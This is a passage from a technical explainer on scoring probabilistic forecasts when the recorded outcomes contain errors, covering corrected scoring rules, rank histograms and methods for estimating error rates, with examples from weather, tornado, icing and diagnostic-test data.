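The thermometer's error already scatters the readings around the truth by 1 degree. The observational-probability method replaces each reading with a distribution, which adds that error a second time and moves the record further from the truth.

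Candille and Talagrand used simulations to measure how imperfect observations affect reliability, resolution and the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of events that a user would have caught against the share of non-events that would have caused a false alarm, as the user varies the probability needed to trigger a warning. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

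| Method | Compared with | Reliability | Resolution | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to members | ignoring the error | better | no significant change | better |
| Noise added to members | performance against the truth | unchanged | worse | worse |
| Observations as probabilities | ignoring the error | worse | better | worse |
| Observations as probabilities | performance against the truth | worse | better if the error is small enough | worse |

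Results from the Canadian weather service's operational ensemble agreed with the simulations on how each method compares with ignoring the error. The perturbed-ensemble method is clearly better for measuring calibration, because it gave the same reliability as a comparison with the truth. It does worse on resolution because the noise pulls forecasts toward the middle. In the example, a 90% forecast became 87%, and a 10% forecast would become 13%, so likely and unlikely days look more alike than they are. The higher resolution under the observational-probability method probably doesn't indicate better forecasts, because outcomes such as 0.69 scatter less around their average than outcomes of 0 and 1.

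The observational-probability method can also give better forecasts worse scores. Suppose the true temperature is half a degree above the threshold and the thermometer's error is again 1 degree. A forecaster who knows the temperature exactly says 100%, but the outcomes average 64%, so a less informed forecaster who says 64% gets a better Brier score. Talagrand and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated performance can fall once forecast error drops below observation error, and say this is quite conceivable for short-range forecasts.

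### A lost day of lead time

Bowler (2008), in *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification of MOGREPS*, measured how observation error affects the apparent skill of the short-range ensemble run by the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. Ignoring the error reduced the forecasts' apparent skill by about one day of lead time, so a three-day forecast would look roughly as good as a four-day forecast really was. The effect was typically largest for the shortest forecasts.

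The arithmetic of squared errors shows why. If the instrument's error is independent of the forecast's error, their squares add:

(measured error)² = (forecast error)² + (instrument error)²

In the workshop slides *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, Bowler (2007) calculated how much observation error inflates the apparent error of wind speed forecasts. The forecasts were compared with weather balloon measurements from about 1.5 km up, with an assumed instrument error of 1.6 m/s. A short-range forecast with a true error of 1.2 m/s would appear to have an error of 2.0 m/s, which is two-thirds too high. For a longer-range forecast, a true error of 4 m/s would appear as 4.3 m/s, only 8% too high. When Bowler added noise matching the observation error to the ensemble members, the rank histogram for wind speed three days ahead became nearly flat.

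These results depend on the estimated observation error of 1.6 m/s, and such errors are difficult to estimate, according to the slides. One approach compares pairs of stations, whose readings differ partly because the weather differs between the two places and partly because the instruments err. The weather difference shrinks as the stations get closer, so a researcher can plot the squared differences between readings against distance and extrapolate to zero distance, where the value is twice the variance of the instrument error. Another approach infers the error from the repeated corrections a weather service makes when it feeds new observations into its model. The methods of subtracting squares and adding noise also both assume that the errors are unrelated to the forecast, to the true value and to one another.

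### What adding noise cannot fix

The perturbed-ensemble method removes one of the incentives to hedge. Suppose the truth has a standard deviation of 2 degrees around the forecast and the thermometer's error is 1 degree. With a large ensemble and normal distributions, the expected CRPS is:

| Expected CRPS, in degrees | Calibrated ensemble (spread 2) | Widened ensemble (spread 2.24) |
|---|---|---|
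| Against the truth | 1.128 | 1.132 |
| Against the thermometer, no allowance for error | 1.265 | 1.262 |
| Against the thermometer, noise added to members | 1.262 | 1.264 |

If observation error is ignored, the widened ensemble scores better than the calibrated one. Adding noise to the members reverses this, but the score still depends on the thermometer's accuracy. Perfect instruments would improve the calibrated ensemble's score from 1.262 to 1.128, so a false trend like the one in the forecasting contest remains possible. Talagrand and colleagues point out that the method tests how well the ensemble predicts the observations, not reality. Ferro considers the existing approaches unsatisfactory and proposes corrected scores that estimate how the ensemble would score against the truth.

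Talagrand and colleagues also discuss removing the error from the observations mathematically, which is called deconvolution. The distribution of readings that follow a given forecast is the distribution of the truth blurred by the instrument's error, so a statistician who knows the blur can in principle undo it. Unlike adding noise, this corrects the observations. Bowler notes that the choice between the two methods makes no difference to rank histograms, which don't measure resolution, but that it matters for yes/no events. Deconvolution needs a lot of data because it magnifies chance fluctuations and because the true distribution has to be estimated separately for each kind of forecast. Talagrand and colleagues calculate that, even without deconvolution, checking a 1-in-50 forecast of an event that occurs four times a year takes at least five years.

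Overstating the observation error is the most dangerous mistake, because it can hide a real fault in the ensemble. In one of the Lorenz experiments, the ensemble had a quarter of the correct starting spread and the observations were exact. Adding unjustified noise to the members still reduced the number of outliers, although a dome in the middle of the histogram revealed the mistake. In simpler cases the histogram would show no sign of it. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 1.6 degrees when it should have 2.0, and the thermometer's true error is 0.9 degrees. If the scorer believes the error is 1.5 degrees, the members after adding noise have a variance of 1.6² + 1.5² = 4.81, and the readings have a variance of 2.0² + 0.9² = 4.81. The rank histogram would be flat even though the ensemble's spread is a fifth too small.

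### Flat histograms from miscalibrated ensembles

Rank histograms can mislead even when the observations are perfect. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) study this problem in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, along with the other test that weather centres rely on, the spread-error relationship. This test compares the average variance of the ensemble members with the average squared error of their mean. The two should be equal in a calibrated ensemble, apart from a small adjustment for the number of members.

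In one of their simulations, the forecasts varied from day to day with four times the variance of the real weather, so they exaggerated every warm or cold spell. The ensemble passed the spread-error test and its rank histogram was flat, but on unusual days the truth consistently lay among the least extreme members, and the ensemble greatly overstated the chance of extreme events. The histogram did not show this because it pools all days, so too many observations in a rank on some days cancelled too few on others. Reliability diagrams for individual events did show the problem.

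A forecaster can even make the wrong correction because of a U-shaped histogram. In another simulation, the members again swung twice as far from normal as the real weather did, though their correlation with the truth was as high as it should be. On a scale where the real weather has a standard deviation of 1, the ensemble's spread was about 0.63 and its typical error was about 1. The histogram was U-shaped, which a forecaster would normally take to mean that the ensemble needs more spread. The correct repair is to halve every member's distance from normal, which also halves the spread to 0.32 and reduces the error to match. When Dirkson and Buehner instead added random noise to the members, the histogram flattened but the forecasts got worse.

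Adding noise to an ensemble to allow for observation error is the same operation as adding noise to widen it. If the ensemble is too narrow, the perturbed-ensemble method can therefore flatten its U-shaped rank histogram, and a scorer could wrongly conclude that instrument error caused the U shape.

This combination of errors occurs in practice. Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's weather service, using an analysis as the reference. In much of the southeastern United States the forecasts varied too much, but after correction for average bias, the spread-error test showed no problem and the rank histogram was roughly flat. Even with the bias removed, the ensemble forecast extreme heat too often.

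They propose checking separately whether the forecasts have the right average, whether they vary as much as the real weather, and whether the ensemble members correlate with the truth as closely as with one another. Observation error still complicates the second and third checks, because the scorer must subtract its variance from the variance of the readings. If the scorer overestimates the error, the real weather will seem less variable than it is, and a sound ensemble will seem to vary too much.

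## Scores corrected to estimate performance against the truth

Adding noise to the forecasts makes the comparison with noisy readings fairer, but the resulting score still depends on the quality of the instrument. Ferro leaves the forecast alone and changes the score. If s(p, x) is an ordinary score, such as the Brier score, the corrected score depends on the forecast and the record, and must satisfy

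E[corrected score(p, Y) | X = x] = s(p, x)

For a given true outcome, the corrected score averaged over the possible recorded outcomes equals the ordinary score against the truth. On a single question the two scores can differ widely because the record may be wrong. Over many questions, the corrected scores average out to the score the forecaster would have earned against the truth.

### The correction for yes/no events

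Let S₁ be the corrected score when the record shows yes and S₀ the corrected score when it shows no. If the event happened, the record shows yes with probability b, so the requirement is

bS₁ + (1 − b)S₀ = s(p, 1)

If the event did not happen, the record shows yes with probability a, and the requirement is

aS₁ + (1 − a)S₀ = s(p, 0)

These are two equations with two unknowns. Multiplying the top one by (1 − a) and the bottom one by (1 − b), then subtracting, eliminates S₀ and leaves (b − a)S₁ on the left. The solution is

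S₁ = [(1 − a)s(p, 1) − (1 − b)s(p, 0)] / (b − a)

S₀ = [b·s(p, 0) − a·s(p, 1)] / (b − a)

The corrected scores equal the ordinary scores when the record is perfect. When the gap is zero, the record is unrelated to the truth, so no formula can recover the truth from it.

The earlier comparison between the honest forecaster and the hedger makes a good test. In it, each event has a 95% chance of happening, and the record flips 10% of outcomes (a = 0.1, b = 0.9).

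| Corrected Brier score | Record shows yes | Record shows no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster (95%) | −0.1100 | 1.0150 | 0.0475 |
| Hedger (86%) | −0.0704 | 0.8296 | 0.0556 |

The averages equal the two forecasters' scores against the truth, and the hedger no longer has an advantage. The false trend also disappears, since the honest forecaster still averages 0.0475 if the organisers cut the flip rate to 2% and use the new rate in the formula.

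Both formulas equal s(p, 0) + z[s(p, 1) − s(p, 0)], where z = (Y − a)/(b − a). In this example, z is 1.125 when the recorded outcome is yes and −0.125 when it is no, so a recorded yes counts as slightly more than one event and a recorded no as slightly less than zero. Out of 1,000 such events, 860 are recorded as yes and 140 as no, and 860 × 1.125 − 140 × 0.125 = 950, the true number of yeses. Ferro's method also covers outcomes with more than two categories, using one equation for each category.

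Machine-learning researchers had already derived the same formula. Natarajan and colleagues (2013) applied it to the training loss, rather than a score, to train classifiers on data with some wrong labels. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) drew on this work to score forecasters, and showed that the corrected score is strictly proper for the truth whenever the original score is strictly proper. This requires that the chance of a false yes and the chance of a false no do not add up to 1, meaning that the gap is not zero.

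Liu and Chen also consider questions for which no record exists. They score each person against another randomly chosen person's report, which they treat as a noisy record whose error rates have to be estimated. On seven sets of human judgements, these scores ranked people much as scores against the correct answers did. The method assumes that people's errors are independent once the truth is fixed, which is doubtful for forecasters who all read the same news.

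### Tornadoes and icing

Ferro's data examples include forecasts of tornadoes and of ice forming on aircraft. If spotters miss some tornadoes but never report a false one, the correction counts each recorded tornado as 1/b tornadoes, where b is the probability that a tornado is recorded.

The best-known tornado forecasts show how much this can matter. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, reprint the results that John Finley, of the US Army's weather service, obtained between March and May 1884:

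| | Tornado recorded | No tornado recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Critics noticed this problem in the same year, and Ebert and Milne discuss it as the accuracy paradox.

Suppose that spotters recorded only half of all tornadoes. The corrected counts would then be 56 tornadoes among Finley's 100 warnings and 46 among his other forecasts. Finley would have made 44 + 46 = 90 mistakes, and a person who never forecasts a tornado would have made 102. If we score the forecasts as probabilities of 0% and 100%, the corrected Brier scores are 0.032 for Finley and 0.036 for the person who never forecasts a tornado. The uncorrected scores favor that person, but the ranking reverses when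 b, the share of tornadoes recorded, is below 56%.

Nobody knows what b was in 1884. The calculation also assumes that spotters were as likely to miss a tornado that Finley had forecast as one he had not. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert say in their slides, *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, that their own correction cannot handle the undercounting of Finley's tornadoes.

Their main example is icing. The usual record comes from pilots, who radio in what they meet, and Briggs and colleagues counted any report stronger than "trace" as ice. Forecasts came from a system that rates the potential for icing between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated any value above 0.5 as a forecast of ice. Their skill score compares the forecaster with someone who never forecasts ice. If false alarms and missed events cost the same, it is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms,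 divided by the number of recorded events. They correct it by replacing the recorded counts with estimates of the true ones, which is algebraically the same correction as Ferro's. (The slides define the error rates as the chance of ice given the report, but the formula works only with the chance of the report given ice.)

To find the error rates, they matched pilots' reports with measurements from specially equipped research aircraft, and used the matching method that gave the most agreement:

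| | Pilot reported ice | Pilot reported no ice |
|---|---|---|
| Research aircraft found ice | 43 | 17 |
| Research aircraft found no ice | 10 | 4 |

Pilots reported ice in 72% of the cases where there was ice (b = 43/60) and in 71% of the cases where there was none (a = 10/14), a difference of 1/420. With these rates, the correction would count each report of ice as 120 events and each report of no ice as minus 300. The main data set has 15,254 pairs of forecasts and reports. Pilots reported ice in 9,189 of them, so the estimated number of true icing events would be about minus 717,000.

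Pilots reported ice 83% of the time when the system forecast it and 49% of the time when it did not. If errors in the reports are unrelated to the forecast, the recorded frequency of ice in each group is a + (b − a) times the true frequency, where a is the probability that a pilot reports ice when there is none and b is the probability when there is. The recorded frequencies of the two groups then can't differ by more than b − a, so b − a must be at least 0.34. The research flights implied a smaller gap, so either they were unrepresentative, which is easy to believe with only 14 ice-free cases, or the errors were related to the forecasts.

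Briggs and colleagues assumed error rates for their main results instead of using the measured ones. They report a skill of 0.342 if the pilots' reports are perfect and 0.227 if one of the error rates is 10%, both highly significant. The counts in the slides give 0.352 for the first figure and don't reproduce the second, so the size of the drop is doubtful. Their published paper, *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, includes a statistical test of whether the corrected skill is real.

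### Temperatures and other measured quantities

For a numerical forecast in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log score is

log σ + (x − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π

Suppose the instrument's reading y is the true value x plus an error that averages zero and has standard deviation ω. The squared distance (y − μ)² is then too large by ω² on average, so the correction subtracts it:

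log σ + [(y − μ)² − ω²]/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π

In the running thermometer example, with an instrument error of 1 degree, the correction removes the widened forecast's advantage:

| Expected log score | Calibrated forecast (spread 2) | Widened forecast (spread 2.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the truth | 2.112 | 2.124 |
| Against the thermometer, uncorrected | 2.237 | 2.224 |
| Against the thermometer, corrected | 2.112 | 2.124 |

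A better thermometer would leave the bottom row unchanged, unlike the scores obtained by adding noise to the ensemble.

For numerical quantities, Ferro proposes corrected versions of the Dawid–Sebastiani score. This score depends on the forecast only through its mean and variance, and it equals twice the log score above, apart from a constant. The correction requires the variance of the instrument's error but not the shape of its distribution, because the calculation uses only the average squared error.

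### Averaging over what may have happened

Naveau and Bessac turn Ferro's condition round. Ferro fixes the truth and averages over possible records. They fix the record y and average the ordinary score over what the truth may have been:

score(f, y) = E[s(f, X) | Y = y]

When the forecast f is the same in every case, Naveau and Bessac's score has the same overall average as the ordinary score against the truth, and it varies less from one reading to the next. The proof uses the law of total variance, by which the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. If we group the days by thermometer reading, Naveau and Bessac's score is the group average of the ordinary scores, so its variance is only the first part of theirs. If we group the days by true temperature, the ordinary score is the group average of Ferro's scores, so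 Ferro's score must vary at least as much as the ordinary one. Naveau and Bessac's score therefore varies least of the three, and Ferro's varies most.

Ferro's score can have a much higher variance than Naveau and Bessac's. If the truth follows a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the best estimate of the truth is a weighted average of the reading and μ₀. With σ₀ = 2 and an instrument error of 1, the reading gets 80% of the weight, so a reading of 23 degrees in a place that averages 18 gives an estimate of 22. Naveau and Bessac's log score uses this estimate in place of the reading, and adds the variance that remains around it (0.8) to its squared distance from the forecast mean. For a forecast with the correct mean, Ferro's score has 2.4 times the variance of theirs. If the instrument error is as large as σ₀, the ratio is 16.

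*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, a later paper by the same two statisticians, tests the idea in simulations. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 readings and tested whether each score could distinguish a perfect forecast from a flawed one. When they computed the ordinary score against noisy readings, the test rejected the perfect forecast too often, and the problem got worse as the noise increased. The new score did about as well as a score computed against the truth.

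They then applied it to 744 hourly wind speed readings from a station in Wisconsin in January 2012. The forecasts came from a weather model run for 24 hours from the start of each day. The standard deviation of the instrument error, 0.5, came from an earlier study by other researchers.

| | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal score, against the truth | 1.76 | 0.73 |
| Against the readings (standard deviation) | 1.97 (1.52) | 0.82 (0.67) |
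| Expected score given the reading (standard deviation) | 1.81 (1.15) | 0.73 (0.48) |

The new score is close to the ideal score and less variable. But nobody observed the true wind, so the ideal score must come from the researchers' fitted distribution of the truth, a bell curve with mean 2.55 and standard deviation 1.23 on a transformed scale. The new score uses the same distribution, so the two scores agree partly because of how they were calculated.

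### Where the probability of the truth comes from

For yes/no events, the expected score given the record has a simple form. If the scorer thinks, after seeing the record, that the event happened with probability π, the score is

π·s(p, 1) + (1 − π)·s(p, 0)

A forecaster gets the average of the two possible scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For the Brier score this equals (p − π)² + π(1 − π), where p is the forecast and π is the probability that the event happened. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so this method ranks forecasters the same way as scoring them against π, as Candille and Talagrand did.

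To calculate π, the scorer needs the error rates and a prior q, the probability assigned to the event before seeing the record. If the recorded outcome is yes, Bayes' rule gives π = bq/[bq + a(1 − q)]. The accuracy of π therefore depends on the accuracy of q.

Correcting with a prior that is right on average can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose half of a large set of events have a 95% chance and the other half a 5% chance, and 10% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. The scorer can't tell the two kinds apart and uses the overall frequency of 50% as the prior. A recorded yes then gives π = 90%, and a recorded no gives π = 10%. The likely events are recorded as yes 86% of the time, so their π averages 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 78.8%. An honest forecast of 95% gets an expected Brier score of 0.193, worse than the 0.172 for the hedger's 86%. The best report is now 78.8%, which is further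 from the truth than 86%, the best report without correction.

The score has the right average only if the prior includes everything the forecasters knew about each event. The weather papers use the distribution of past weather as the prior. This works for a forecast that never changes, but it gives the wrong average for one that responds to the day's conditions. Ferro's score avoids this problem because it doesn't use the distribution of the truth.

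A scorer could take the prior for each question from a forecaster, which creates a different problem. Suppose a set of events each has an 80% chance. An optimist says 90% and a pessimist says 70%, so they are equally wrong and have the same Brier score against the truth, 0.170. With 10% of outcomes flipped, the expected scores given the record are:

| Prior | Optimist (90%) | Pessimist (70%) |
|---|---|---|
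| 90%, from the optimist | 0.121 | 0.146 |
| 80%, the true chance | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 70%, from the pessimist | 0.202 | 0.186 |

Each forecaster wins when the scorer uses that forecaster's opinion as the prior. This bias doesn't require bad faith, and it would be hard to spot in a contest whose judges share some entrants' views. More data doesn't remove the bias, but a more accurate record does, because π then depends less on the prior.

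### An improper CRPS and its repair

Some plausible corrections are flawed, including a version of the CRPS that Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir proposed in 2012 to allow for observation error. The ordinary CRPS integrates the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the observed value. Their version replaces the step with the smooth cumulative distribution of the instrument's error, centred on the reading.

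*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that this score is improper. If the readings follow a distribution Q, the expected score is lowest for a forecaster who reports Q blurred by the instrument's error. The readings already contain that error, so the best-scoring report is the distribution of the truth blurred twice. In the thermometer example, a forecaster would score best by reporting a spread of 2.45 degrees.

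This repair works for many improper scores. For each forecast P, the scorer finds the report P\* that would have the best expected score if P were correct, then grades the forecaster as though they had reported P\*. Forecasters no longer gain by misreporting, because the scorer has already made the best adjustment for them. Here P\* is P with the instrument's noise added.

| Scoring rule | Spread that scores best |
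|---|---|
| Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir's CRPS | 2.45 degrees |
| The same score after the repair | 2.24 degrees |
| Ordinary CRPS, with noise added to the forecast | 2.00 degrees |

The repaired score is proper for forecasts of the readings rather than the truth. Brehmer and Gneiting therefore suggest the rule in the bottom row when the noise is independent and additive. This rule is the perturbed-ensemble method again, and they refer readers to Ferro for its drawbacks.

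### Testing whether two forecasters differ

Sometimes scores need no correction. Economists often test whether two forecasters are equally good by averaging the difference between their losses and checking whether that average could be due to chance. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, study when such a test remains valid if the recorded outcomes contain errors. They assume that the recorded outcomes are right on average, given everything known when the forecasts were made.

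Errors in the record don't change the average difference between two forecasters' squared errors. An error e changes that difference by 2e times the gap between their forecasts, which averages zero. The variance of the instrument's error adds equally to both forecasters' scores and cancels, so the scorer doesn't need to know it. In the log score above, the error adds ω²/(2σ²) on average, which doesn't cancel when forecasters state different spreads.

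Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that only one family of losses, the Bregman losses, has this property, and that these losses suit only forecasts of an average. Losses for forecasts of a median or any other quantile therefore lack it. For example, if the truth has a spread of 2 degrees, its 90th percentile is 2.56 degrees above the forecast mean, but the 90th percentile of the readings is 2.87 degrees above. A test against the thermometer would favour the higher figure, however many days it covered. In their simulations, the problems with unsuitable losses got worse as the sample grew. They urge extreme caution about published comparisons of inflation and GDP forecasts that use absolute error, the loss for medians.

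Errors in the recorded outcomes still make real differences between forecasts harder to detect. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared forecasts of US economic growth made one, two and four quarters ahead, using a measure of growth based on spending, one based on income, and a more precise one that combines both. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be the most accurate, and the evidence for this was strongest with the combined measure.

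The yes/no record violates the assumption that recorded outcomes are right on average, since events with a 95% chance are recorded as happening 86% of the time. Replacing each recorded outcome Y with z = (Y − a)/(b − a) corrects this. Here a is the probability of recording a yes when the true outcome is no, and b is the probability of recording a yes when it is yes. The corrected Brier score can therefore compare forecasters fairly when the uncorrected one can't.

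### What the correction costs

Dividing by b − a magnifies random variation along with everything else. One way to measure this effect is to count the questions needed for the expected difference between the corrected Brier scores of the honest forecaster at 95% and the hedger at 86% to reach twice its standard error.

| Share of outcomes flipped | Gap | What a recorded yes counts as | What a recorded no counts as | Questions needed |
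|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | about 94 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.06 | −0.06 | about 210 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | about 370 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | about 2,700 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | about 11,900 |

A contest with a flip rate of 10% needs four times as many questions as one whose outcomes are all recorded correctly. At a flip rate of 40% it needs more than a hundred times as many, and few contests have that many questions.

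Individual corrected scores also look strange. With 10% of outcomes flipped, the honest forecaster gets −0.11 for a recorded yes, which is better than the perfect Brier score of 0. A bell-curve forecast that agrees exactly with the thermometer gets a better log score than it would if it agreed exactly with the truth. These scores are needed to offset the excessive penalties when the record is wrong, but they make a single corrected score almost meaningless. With the log score, a forecaster who says 100% gets an infinitely good corrected score for a recorded yes and an infinitely bad one for a recorded no, so the average is undefined as soon as both occur. Organisers who want to use the corrected log score must therefore forbid forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%.

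The correction also assumes that error rates are the same at every forecast level, which was not true of the thermometer and the 30-degree threshold. A scorer who applied the overall error rate of 10.8% to events forecast at 99% would estimate that they happened 111% of the time, and would reward forecasters for exaggerating.

Finally, the scorer has to supply the flip rates a and b, and wrong values can change which forecaster wins. Suppose the true flip rate is 10% but the scorer believes it is 5%. The corrected score then treats the 95% events as if they happened 90% of the time, and the hedger still beats the honest forecaster. If the scorer believes the rate is 15%, the corrected score treats the events as if they happened 101% of the time, and a forecaster who says 100% wins. The honest forecaster beats both rivals only if the scorer's figure is between about 5.6% and 12.1%.

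## Correcting calibration error and estimating how often the record is wrong

A scorer who knows the error rates a and b can also correct a reliability diagram. Errors in the record turn a true frequency m into a recorded frequency of a + (b − a)m, and solving for m gives

corrected frequency = (recorded frequency − a) / (b − a)

In the example of 1,000 events forecast at 90%, the record flipped 5% of outcomes and showed 860 yeses. The corrected frequency is (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.90, so these forecasts are calibrated. Doing this in every bin corrects the whole diagram, and the average distance between the forecasts and the corrected frequencies is a noise-corrected ECE.

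A scorer who thinks the flip rate is 3% gets (0.86 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.883 and still finds the forecaster overconfident, by 1.7 points instead of 4. One who thinks it is 8% gets 0.929 and finds the forecaster underconfident. In general, a scorer who uses the estimates â and b̂ gets a corrected frequency that is off by

[(1 − m)(a − â) + m(b − b̂)] / (b̂ − â)

Nearly all of the error comes from b for likely events and from a for unlikely ones. If an event has a 1% chance and the record is nearly perfect, misjudging a by one percentage point either doubles the corrected frequency or reduces it to zero, while the same mistake about b changes it by 0.01 points.

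Dividing by the gap also multiplies the variance of the recorded frequency by 1/(b − a)². The last column below is for 1,000 forecasts of 90%.

| Share of outcomes flipped | Gap | 1/(b − a)² | Standard error of corrected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 points |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 7.8 points |

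These chance errors don't cancel in the ECE because it adds up distances, which are never negative. At a flip rate of 30%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 forecasts in each bin would have a corrected ECE of about 3 points.

### Auditing a sample

The most direct way to estimate a and b is to check a random sample of the recorded outcomes more carefully. Suppose the scorer audits 200 of the 1,000 events. About 180 of them happened and 20 did not, so the audit would find about nine missed events and one false yes. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points for b and 4.9 for a. Using these rates to correct the frequency for all 1,000 events gives a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is no better than counting the 200 audited events alone. The audit is worthwhile when the same error rates apply to thousands of other forecasts.

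The audited sample has to be random. Of the 140 noes in the record, 45 are for events that happened, so an auditor who checked only the noes would find 32% of them wrong, even though the record as a whole is right 95% of the time. The share of noes that are wrong depends on how common the event is. Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that the chance of a positive medical test being correct likewise varies between populations, even when the test's error rates are the same.

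The auditor can also be wrong. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, note that researchers who treat an imperfect standard as perfect overestimate the errors of anything they compare with it. For example, a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when a physician's diagnosis counts as the truth. A scorer who treated the auditor as perfect would likewise overestimate the record's errors, correct too much, and make forecasters look underconfident.

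### Why one source is not enough

Sometimes an audit is impossible because no better evidence exists. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined standard of truth.

A single source isn't enough to determine its own error rates, even with unlimited data. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami give an example in which forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the recorded frequency at each forecast p is 0.35 + 0.3p. The reliability diagram would be the same if a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, which gives a true ECE of 12.5 points, or if a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which gives 15.6 points.

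A second source helps, but it isn't enough to determine how often each source is wrong. Suppose two sources both record "yes" for 31% of events and both record "no" for another 31%. They disagree about the rest, with each source alone recording "yes" for 19% of events. If half the events happened, both sources could have error rates of about 25.5%, or one could be wrong 10% of the time and the other 35%.

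Walter and Irwig explain the problem by counting the unknowns and the data. The unknowns are two error rates for each source and the base rate, which is the share of events that truly happened. The data are the number of events with each pattern of answers, and one of these counts can be calculated from the others and the total.

| Sources | Unknown quantities | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
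| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

### Two sources and two groups

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two sources. If the events fall into two groups with different base rates, and each source has the same error rates in both groups, there are six independent counts from which to estimate six unknowns.

Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 events an 80% chance and another 1,000 a 20% chance, and that two datasets, A and B, each record which events happened:

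| Forecast | Both say yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 609 | 161 | 51 | 179 |
| 20% | 156 | 74 | 84 | 686 |

1. Dataset A says yes to 77% of the first group and 23% of the second, a difference of 54 points. For B the figures are 66% and 24%, a difference of 42 points. Each difference equals the dataset's gap times the difference between the base rates, so B's gap is 42/54, or 7/9, of A's.
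2. If the answers were unrelated, both datasets would say yes to 0.77 × 0.66 = 50.8% of the first group. They do so for 60.9%, an excess of 0.1008, and the excess in the second group is the same. If the datasets err independently, the excess equals A's gap × B's gap × m(1 − m), where m is the group's base rate. Dividing by 7/9 gives 0.1296 for the square of A's gap times m(1 − m).
3. This quantity also equals (0.77 − a)(b − 0.77) in the first group and (0.23 − a)(b − 0.23) in the second, where a and b are A's error rates. Setting both to 0.1296 gives a + b = 1 and ab = 0.0475, so a = 0.05 and b = 0.95.

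The base rates are therefore (0.77 − 0.05)/0.90 = 80% and (0.23 − 0.05)/0.90 = 20%, and the forecaster is calibrated. For dataset B, the same arithmetic gives a = 0.10 and b = 0.80. The calculation uses the forecasts only to separate more likely events from less likely ones, so it would also work for a miscalibrated forecaster.

The equations have a second solution, in which both datasets are usually wrong and the base rates are reversed. The scorer has to rule it out by assuming that at least one dataset is better than chance.

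Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used data on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In a separate study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates agree well with the estimates, but the study could not be used to check the false alarm rates because all its patients had tuberculosis.

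The groups must have clearly different base rates, because otherwise small chance variations in the counts produce large changes in the estimates. For example, *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance for Brucellosis diagnosis*, a study of a bacterial disease of livestock, divides animals by species (cattle or buffalo) and blood test result (positive or negative), giving four groups whose base rates the researchers expected to differ.

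The requirement that each source have equal error rates in both groups is harder to meet. Walter and Irwig mention that breast tissue changes with age, so the error rates of breast cancer screening may differ between age groups. Forecasts have a similar problem when errors concentrate in close cases, as in the thermometer example with the 30-degree threshold.

*Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, on a test for tuberculosis in cattle, recommends combining a small pilot study that uses a trusted standard with a larger study that doesn't. It finds that this gives more precise estimates than the larger study alone, even if the standard is not quite perfect.

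### Three or more sources

With three sources, the groups are unnecessary. The seven independent counts give the share of yeses from each source, the excess agreement of each pair, and how often all three report yes. These determine the six error rates and the base rate.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for dealing with errors in patients' records that works for any number of observers. It starts with a guess about each event, such as the majority answer, and calculates how often each observer departs from it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each event happened, giving more weight to the more accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the figures settle. Dawid and Skene call it a slow but sure way to reach the best-fitting estimates.

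Walter and Irwig applied this kind of model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently judged whether each X-ray showed thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men and none saw it in 1,513.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases missed, from the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
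| Share of cases missed, if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| False alarms, from the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

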